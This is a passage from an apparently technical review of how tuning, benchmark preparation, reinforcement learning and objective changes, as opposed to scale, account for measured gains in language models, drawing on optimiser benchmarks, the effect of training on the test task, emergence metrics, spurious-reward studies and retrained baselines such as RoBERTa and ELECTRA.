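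Suppose optimiser A would have a loss of 2.90 without bouncing, but bouncing adds 0.20. Optimiser B would have a loss of 2.95, and bouncing adds only 0.10. Partway through training, B looks better, at 3.05 against 3.10. Once the learning rate has fallen to zero, the bouncing stops and A is better by 0.05. A comparison made before then partly measures bouncing, which won't affect the finished model.

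### Disagreements between careful studies

Equal tuning has not produced an agreed ranking of optimisers. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters with 11 optimisers. Many of the optimisers beat AdamW in short runs, but some of those leads shrank as training went on. At the largest size, Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and MARS highest, above Muon.

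Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of how the parameters should change, and AdEMAMix and MARS are designed to average out this noise. The two teams also used different learning rates for their larger models.

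A later experiment supports the explanation based on batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers at each of several batch sizes, training on about 1.7 billion tokens each time. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP was third. They also proved that such a reversal can happen in a simple mathematical model even when both methods are optimally tuned. Strong curvature corrections speed up progress in flat directions but also magnify noise, so they can do worse than weaker ones with small batches and better with large batches.

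Researchers also disagree about whether the new optimisers lose their advantage as models grow. Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) as the network became wider, and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the speedup quickly disappeared.

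This could explain some of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. A full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW only. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, the comparison would understate Muon's advantage.

Some of the same researchers later reported a way to keep more of the gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) introduced Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of controlling it through weight decay. With 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its lead grew with longer training. It started slightly behind and moved ahead as the learning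 rate fell, so anyone judging it early in training would have rejected it. An 8-billion-parameter model also ended with a loss 0.04 lower than its AdamW baseline, but the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, so that result doesn't meet the first study's standard.

The shrinking advantage was therefore probably not a fixed property of these optimisers. Still, the carefully tuned studies found that Muon's gain was roughly 1.1× to 1.4× near a billion parameters, well below the 2× that one of Byrnes's critics suggested. Developers have adopted Muon anyway. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), every disclosed pretraining optimiser among 28 top-scoring language models was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Most of the other proposed replacements are missing from that list, which is consistent with their advantages being small, though developers may also prefer a familiar method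 for an expensive run.

### What a sound ablation needs

The lead that an experiment measures has three parts:

measured lead = g(N, D, B) + (s_old − s_new) + noise

Here g is the new method's real advantage, which can depend on parameters N, training tokens D and batch size B. Each s term is how far a method falls short of its own best result because of imperfect tuning. A sound ablation must make the second and third parts small and measure the first under more than one set of conditions.

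Tuning both methods with the same number of trial runs makes the two shortfalls more alike and gives each method the same number of chances at a lucky score. If 25 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. With the variation that Zhao and colleagues measured, that is 0.4 points, almost as much as the smallest lead they counted as a possible improvement. Researchers should therefore rerun the winning settings with new seeds. They also need to search a wide enough range of settings. Lee and colleagues note that many papers reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the range was wide enough.

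Because g can change with model size, training length and batch size, it should be measured at more than one setting. Muon was the best optimiser at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times that ratio. Each comparison should also run until the learning rate has finished falling, and include tests other than loss. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers (Ranganath, 2026), would add running time, memory use and communication between chips, since a method that needs fewer tokens may still take longer.

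The same precautions apply when comparing datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that even small changes in learning rate can change which of two datasets looks better in small runs. A dataset that looks better at one learning rate may just be better suited to that rate.

Nobody can meet all these standards at frontier scale. Semenov and colleagues used about 30,000 GPU hours on models of at most 720 million parameters. Above a certain size, researchers have to predict the settings from smaller runs, so the result depends on both the method and the accuracy of the prediction. The cleanest ablations therefore cover only small models, so they can't rule out the gains that Gundlach and colleagues expect to appear at larger scale.

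### Tuning, methods and size

These audits mostly find gains that researchers wrongly credited to a new method. This is the opposite of crediting scale with a recipe change, but correcting it doesn't automatically make scale more important. Retuning AdamW gives a real 2× saving to anyone who was using the GPT-3 learning rate, so a historical comparison of released models should count it as a recipe gain. It would be wrong to credit that gain to a new optimiser, or to count it twice by adding the optimiser's claimed 2× to the 2× from tuning.

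Poor tuning can also exaggerate the benefit of scale. Suppose a well-tuned small model reaches a loss of 3.40 and a well-tuned large one reaches 3.00. If unsuitable settings add 0.20 to the small model's loss but only 0.02 to the large one's, the benefit of scale appears to be 0.58 instead of 0.40. Porian and colleagues found this pattern with Kaplan's settings. Settings chosen for a small model may instead suit a large one badly, which hides some of the benefit of scale.

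## Benchmark preparation, reasoning training and the measurement of capability

Equal tuning makes two training runs comparable, but a test of the finished models can still favour one for reasons unrelated to how much it learned. Developers know which tests outsiders will use. If one developer adds practice questions for those tests to the training text and another does not, the first developer's model scores higher at the same compute, and a regression counts the difference as better methods.

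### Training on the test task

Training on the test task means training a model on questions of the same kind as the test's. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish it from contamination, where the test's own questions end up in the training text. Training on the test task breaks no rule, and developers began to mention it in their reports in late 2023. For example, Alibaba put instruction data into the pretraining of its Qwen models, and Meta chose Llama 3's data mixture partly by how trial models did on benchmarks.

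Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They fitted accuracy A with

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. Accuracy stays at r until log compute passes the threshold c_e, then rises linearly. The newer models' advantage at equal compute is θ.

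They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and fitted the formula again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. They repeated the comparison on other tests with the same practice material:

| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Remaining gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
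| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Of the remaining gaps, only the last two are statistically significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, but MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the lead was no longer significant.

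Memorising test questions can't easily explain these leads, because the leads depend on how the questions are presented. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, testers normally compare the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, newer models led by 12 and 11 points on the same questions. Scoring MMLU without listing the options reduced the newer models' lead to under a point.

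The fine-tuning settings might have suited older models better. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, so the researchers lowered it for them. As a check, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' rates unchanged. The MMLU gap after practice changed only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

These results weaken the evidence for shared progress in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, which used MMLU-Pro. All of their 7.5-fold gain came between their first period and their second, which began in late 2023, just when these practices spread. If practice explains a third of that gain in log-odds, as it does of the lead on ordinary MMLU-Pro, the gain falls to about 3.8-fold. If practice explains two-thirds, as in the four-option version, it falls to 1.9-fold. These figures are rough because the two samples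 differ.

However, training recipes can improve even when scores at equal compute stay the same. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal for its size, so it should have done worse. Under the scaling-law constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, making up that disadvantage is equivalent to using about six times the compute. A comparison at equal training compute misses this gain.

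### Emergence as an attribution problem

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, with accuracy no better than chance in small models and rising sharply above a certain size. Researchers call these abilities emergent. Scale is a natural explanation for them because no smaller model showed them.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 70% to 90% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 35% to 60%, so the score jumps even though the underlying ability improves steadily. They therefore recommend continuous measures such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

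Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp jump on MMLU when they used the Brier score, but fine-tuning on practice examples moved the jump to lower compute. Among the older models, the threshold for beating chance fell 23-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs before fine-tuning to 5.6 × 10^20 after 64,000 practice examples. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after it.

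The two explanations can both be right, since a test may demand long exact answers and also use an unfamiliar format. On MMLU, many small models had apparently learned some of the material but could not yet match an answer to its letter. The original jump required scale under the old training recipe, but a little extra data produced the same ability in models with far less compute, so scale alone does not explain it.

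### What 92 open models add to size and tokens

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and recorded their design and the make-up of their training text. Where developers hadn't described the text, they generated text freely from the model and classified the output. They then trained decision trees to predict test scores, first from only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, then with the other features added.

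The extra features reduced the average error on every test, by 3% to 28%. Some of the errors, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

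Parameter and token counts provide most of the predictive accuracy, especially on MMLU, but they may also identify the training recipe. Few developers trained on exactly 15 trillion tokens, so a decision tree can learn to associate that number with Llama 3 and its data. A smooth formula using the same two inputs had an MMLU error of 8.4 points, twice the tree's. Part of the difference could come from the threshold on MMLU, which a smooth formula can't fit, and part from the tree identifying model families. The 3–28% range is therefore more likely to understate the recipe's role than to overstate it.

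Data composition mattered more than architecture. Models with more than 20–25% code in their training text did better at programming but worse on language tests, and Liu and colleagues suggest 15–25% as a compromise. Their own training runs, using small models with 460 million parameters, largely supported this. After adjustment for publication bias, common design choices improved accuracy by only about 1.5 to 3.4 points. However, the study is observational and leaves out optimiser settings, mixture-of-experts models and all post-training.

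### Reasoning models and the missing compute

Pretraining compute was a reasonable measure of scale while nearly all of a developer's compute went into pretraining. For reasoning models, the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating answers also matters. Reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, but the amount increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. A model that writes fifteen times as many tokens per answer uses fifteen times the compute to answer, and its training total includes none of this.

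Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the combined effect in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve of test score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate each reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain over its likely base model. On GPQA, o1's estimated gain over GPT-4o was about 9×. Across three science and mathematics tests, and a similar comparison of Anthropic's models, estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

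Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which allowed a rough separation of the gains from reasoning training and from longer answers. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a 10× gain would be roughly 3× from each. This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 is simply Claude 3.5 with reasoning training. It also attributes some of the gain from answer-time compute to training, because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens even with extended thinking off.

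Ho and Berg's 10× saving applies only to training compute, so the overall saving depends on how much people use the model. A compute-optimal model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times the parameters, so generating each token takes 3.2 times as much compute. Extended thinking made answers 10 to 20 times as long. If they are 15 times as long, the reasoning model starts to use more total compute than the larger model once the short versions of its answers would add up to about 2.3 times its training tokens.

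The gain from reasoning also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that scores each thinking setting as a separate test-taker, raising the thinking budget from low to medium produced an average gain of 0.42 on the ability scale for spatial and intuitive problems, but 0.17 for constraint-satisfaction problems. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, does not count reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain, because it changes what a model can do. Ho and Berg concede part of this point, since matching very large gains through pretraining would require more text than exists.

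### How the recipe shapes reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this stage by itself. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and described its success rate R on held-out problems by

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

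R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe change can raise the ceiling or only bring the model to the same ceiling with less compute.

Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined for results between those levels, because the lower-precision version could not reach them with any amount of compute. Other changes mainly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling. Replacing the DAPO training objective with CISPO in the finished recipe raised B from 1.77 to 2.01. If the midpoint stayed the same, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to achieve 90% of the possible gain.

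How much credit each change gets again depends on the order in which the changes are made. The precision fix mattered a great deal in the starting recipe, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the small one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, so part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from pretraining. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so reducing idle time counts as a gain, which it wouldn't if they had measured FLOPs.

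Their curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, predicted the rest, but that doesn't establish that the ceiling is real. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling, and finds that both fit almost perfectly. Both also predict mathematics scores well up to twice the fitted compute, so runs of ordinary length aren't enough to distinguish them.

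### Retesting the published gains

Academic groups published many reinforcement learning methods in early 2025, often with large gains on AIME. AIME is a US school competition with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

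They then retested published models with ten runs each on the small tests and settings tuned for each method. Most models made by applying reinforcement learning to a small distilled DeepSeek model showed no meaningful improvement over it. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 helps to show which gains carried over to newer problems:

| Model | Added training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
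|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| OpenThinker | Imitating a larger model's reasoning | +18.2 | +18.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting and that imitation generalises better. The first two rows show that overfitting isn't inevitable, and imitation also benefits from the larger model's training, which the comparison doesn't count. Their verdict may also be slightly harsh. They say FastCuRL's gains don't carry over significantly, but it improved by 4.7 points on AIME 2025, more than twice the standard error from run-to-run variation. However, the test has only 30 problems, so the choice of problems adds further uncertainty. The models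 in the table above all have at most 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning at frontier labs.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of a gain depends on the reward being right. Normally the model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. They replaced correctness with other signals, including a coin toss. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% and improved as follows:

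| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from another source. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse. The Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code that it can't run, and the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during coin-toss training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. The shift to code explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and been right at the original rate, the score would still have been about 10 points lower than it was after training.

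In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They show that clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits even when rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, sets out two rival explanations. The first is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The second is that stronger models benefit more in general. In support of this, the clipping effect looks too small to explain the gains, and some non-Qwen models also improve.

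The results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, are consistent with contamination. The substitute rewards changed scores on it by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by memorisation of training problems. An OLMo-2 checkpoint trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems, provided the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The training apparently brought out a skill the model already had.

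An underestimated starting score exaggerates such gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same Qwen model, before reinforcement learning, at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Against that baseline, Shao and colleagues' final scores would be gains of 14 points for correct rewards and 6 or 7 for random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

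### Dividing credit between the base model, training and answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated these contributions more directly. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the original's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

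Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. A user could get that part without training the model. The later substitutions added another 56%. Substituting the untrained model's own first choice at the same positions recovered much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model something about which choices to make later in an answer, as well as how to begin one.

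Each substituted token changes everything written after it, so the 4% figure does not justify crediting the base model with the other 96%. Answers also grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, so part of the recovered gain came with extra compute at answer time. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 30% of problems at least once, more than the trained model's average on a single attempt. Much of the gain therefore came from finding solutions more reliably, but choosing the right one among 16 attempts requires some way to check them.

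A no-reasoning baseline is hard to define because many models reason in writing even when a tester expects only an answer. According to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 41% of GSM8K problems. Across 36 models, changing the no-reasoning baseline reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in about one in five pairs.

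### Telling ability from preparation

Targeted training can also produce real ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which better prepared runners for the thin air. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and it became standard. A model that has practised thousands of mathematics problems may likewise have become better at mathematics, and someone who needs problems solved has no reason to discount that improvement.

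One way to distinguish benchmark preparation from capability is to change a test's format while keeping its content. The newer models' lead on MMLU nearly vanished when testers stopped listing the answer options, so it mostly reflected skill with the format. Another way is to use problems written after training. On these, Open Reasoner Zero's gain looks real, but LIMR's does not. For reinforcement learning, a run with random rewards can serve as a control. Only the gain beyond the control's depends on the reward being correct, and on MATH-500 that was under 8 of the 29 points gained.

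Giving models the same practice data shows how little training a weaker model needs to catch up. The MMLU practice set had about 30 million tokens, and three passes through it amounted to less than 0.01% of the text Meta used to train Llama 2. A lead that disappears after so little training is poor evidence of years of progress in methods. A lead that persists may be real, or the practice may not have suited the test, as with MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question.

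Testing models on tasks that developers did not train them for shows how far an ability extends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures, all three of which concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. These results are consistent with real but narrow gains, although the fourth measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

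## How often gains credited to scale had another cause

Nobody knows how often gains credited to scale had another cause, because nobody has taken a random sample from a list of claims about scale and done a matched training run for each one. Instead, researchers have retested the claims that interested them, often because a result looked doubtful. This makes errors look more common than they are. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, and researchers retest half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones. Out of 1,000 claims, they would retest 50 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so about 36% of the retested claims would fail. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that more experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

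Claims about scale are also hard to count because they are often unstated. When a developer releases a larger model with a better score, readers may infer that scale produced the gain or that the gain required scale. An experiment that gets the same result with less compute shows that the gain didn't require scale, but scale may still have produced it in the larger model.

### Tuning and the LSTM

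The clearest early case concerns recurrent networks, now mostly of historical interest. By 2017, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by automatic search, had beaten the older LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested all three in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout for each design, and it needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

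| Network | Published perplexity (parameters) | Perplexity after tuning (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, small | 73.9 (9 million) | 59.6 (10 million) |
| LSTM, large | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 (24 million) |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 (24 million) |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 (24 million) |

Tuning helped the LSTM far more than its rivals, probably because the rivals' inventors had already tuned them well. It also cut the larger LSTM's lead over the smaller one from 4.9 points in the published results to 1.3, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of about 1.0 the smallest they can trust. The lead was small partly because Penn Treebank has only about a million words, which a large network can easily memorise, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size in models trained on trillions of tokens.

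Borrowed settings caused a similar problem on WikiText-2, which is about twice the size of Penn Treebank. An LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, while one with 10 million parameters and its own settings reached 69.1. Someone who compared those two results would conclude that smaller networks are better.

### Retraining BERT

Google trained BERT, a 2018 model, by hiding 15% of the tokens in a passage and having the model predict them from the rest. BERT labels and classifies text instead of writing it, so it is not a direct ancestor of today's chatbots. A year later, the XLNet paper reported much better scores with a different objective, predicting tokens in varying orders.

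*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and its fill-in-the-blank objective but changed almost everything else about the training, in stages. The compute figures below are estimates from *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020). MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension.

| Training run | Text | Compute, relative to BERT | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
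|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 1× | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 3.4× | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 3.4× | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, more text and five times the steps | 160 GB | 17× | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| XLNet, BERT's text | 13 GB | Not given | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| XLNet, more text | 126 GB | 21× | 89.8 | 88.8 |

The old objective therefore matched the new one once both had similar compute. The comparison may be slightly unfair to XLNet, since Liu and colleagues tuned only their own model. They acknowledge that other methods might also improve with more tuning.

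Two-thirds of RoBERTa's gain over BERT on MNLI came in the first stage, which also used 3.4 times the compute, so the gain does not prove that BERT merely had poor settings, though it is often cited as proof. In tests on a smaller model at equal compute, dropping BERT's second training task, judging whether two passages belong together, raised the MNLI score from 84.0 to 84.7. The score was 84.6 after also switching to RoBERTa's batch size. If the larger model responded similarly, these changes explain under a third of the 2.4 points gained in the first stage, and much of the rest may come from compute.

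At the same compute, training on ten times as much text at first added only 0.3 points on MNLI. This is surprising because the run on BERT's text must have gone through it more than 100 times.

### Changing the objective

BERT learns only from the 15% of tokens that training hides. Clark and colleagues wanted a model to learn from all of them. In their method, ELECTRA, a small network fills the blanks with plausible guesses, and the main network labels every token as original or replaced. They compared the two objectives with the same model size, text and compute, and measured the average score on GLUE, a set of language tests:

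| Parameters | Training FLOPs | BERT | ELECTRA | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | 75.1 | 79.9 | 4.8 |
| 110 million | 6.4 × 10^19 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 2.9 |
| 335 million | 7.1 × 10^20 | 87.2 | 89.0 | 1.8 |

Interpolating between BERT's scores gives ELECTRA a compute-equivalent gain of about 13× for the small model and 4× for the middle one. These figures are rough because the largest models also had more text. ELECTRA's lead at the largest size is partly due to a weak baseline. A RoBERTa run with 10% less compute scored 87.9, which would cut the lead to 1.1 points.

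In an intermediate version where the main network learned only from the hidden positions, ELECTRA's score fell from 85.0 to 82.4, almost back to BERT's 82.2, so learning from every token accounts for most of the difference. Compute still mattered more than the objective over this range. Going from the smallest model to the largest added 9.1 points with ELECTRA and 12.1 with BERT. ELECTRA is evidence that high scores did not require that much compute, although more compute does raise them.

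The distinction between scale and training recipe also applies to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google in 2022. On some tasks, PaLM's smaller versions barely improved with size, and only the largest did well. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) continued PaLM's training on its original text with a mixture of objectives called UL2R. The model had to continue a passage in half of the examples and fill in missing spans in the other half. This extra training used 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16% to the compute.

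On several of these tasks, performance then began to rise at 62 billion parameters. On two of them, following directions and recognising shapes from drawing commands, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion-parameter one. A partly trained PaLM that received the extra phase also matched the finished PaLM on 26 ordinary language tasks with less than half the compute.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the new objective, because Tay and colleagues also let the model attend to the whole prompt in both directions and lowered the learning rate during the extra phase. They think the bidirectional attention helps explain the results on directions and shapes. Lowering the learning rate can improve a partly trained model by itself, as the optimiser studies found. A control that continued with the old objective and the same low learning rate would have separated these effects.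 Tay and colleagues also picked tasks on which the smaller PaLM models had done badly, so some improvement was likely anyway.

### Multi-token prediction and diffusion

More recent work on training objectives has produced smaller gains. In multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, the model has K extra output heads, and the k-th head predicts the token k + 1 places ahead. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) explains that training adds the losses from these heads, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary next-token loss.

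Multi-token prediction may account for some of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, but small controlled tests don't show a consistent benefit from it. *KORMo* (2025), which describes the development of a Korean language model, compares it with next-token prediction under identical conditions on 60 billion tokens. Multi-token prediction helped on some tests of reasoning and factual recall but hurt on others, and the developers kept next-token prediction. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) also found inconsistent gains and suggest that predicting exact future tokens is too hard. Their alternative, ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, did better overall in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though they were testing their own method. These results don't rule out a benefit from multi-token prediction at DeepSeek-V3's scale.

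Diffusion language models are a bigger departure. They learn to restore a randomly hidden share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and can then write many tokens in parallel. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they overtake autoregressive models, which predict the next token, when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Autoregressive models still lead near the compute-optimal point.

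Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, looked for the cause of that advantage. They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes through 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, default settings | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with tokens hidden at random | 48.0% |
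| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Randomly masking tokens gave the autoregressive model nearly all of diffusion's advantage, and standard regularization helped it more. The default autoregressive model had begun to overfit about a quarter of the way through training, so diffusion's original lead came largely from comparing it with a baseline that had unsuitable settings. But Gao and colleagues don't report a diffusion model with stronger weight decay or dropout, so their table is unfair in the other direction. Random masking may also explain why RoBERTa could reuse BERT's text so many times.

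Another common claim is that diffusion models need 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models with up to 10^20 FLOPs and reproduced the gap, at 17.8×. The usual score is an upper limit on the loss, and it averages over random generation orders that the models never use in practice. Computing the exact loss of the same models, in the order they actually generate text, reduced the gap to 12.8×. Newer designs that generate text in blocks of 32 tokens reduced it to 7.8×.

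Wang and colleagues describe about a third of the original gap as an artefact of scoring. On a log scale, which suits multipliers better, scoring accounts for 11% of the gap and the newer designs for 17%, so over 70% remains. Using blocks of four tokens reduces the gap further, to 3.0×, but it also moves the model partway from diffusion to next-token prediction, which is what a block of one token would amount to. The team used one learning rate throughout, so tuning could explain some of the remaining gap.

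A much smaller study, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that diffusion training took only 4.7% longer than autoregressive training for the same number of steps. This is consistent with the larger gap, which is in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

### GPT-3's compute with a 2025 recipe

Whole recipes can be compared when two models from different years used similar compute. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for training the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one. Assuming the GPUs ran at 40% of full speed, the smaller model's roughly 210,000 hours come to about 3.0 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10^23. But the recipes were very different. Only 3.6 billion of gpt-oss-20b's parameters are active for each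 token, so that much compute implies around 14 trillion training tokens.

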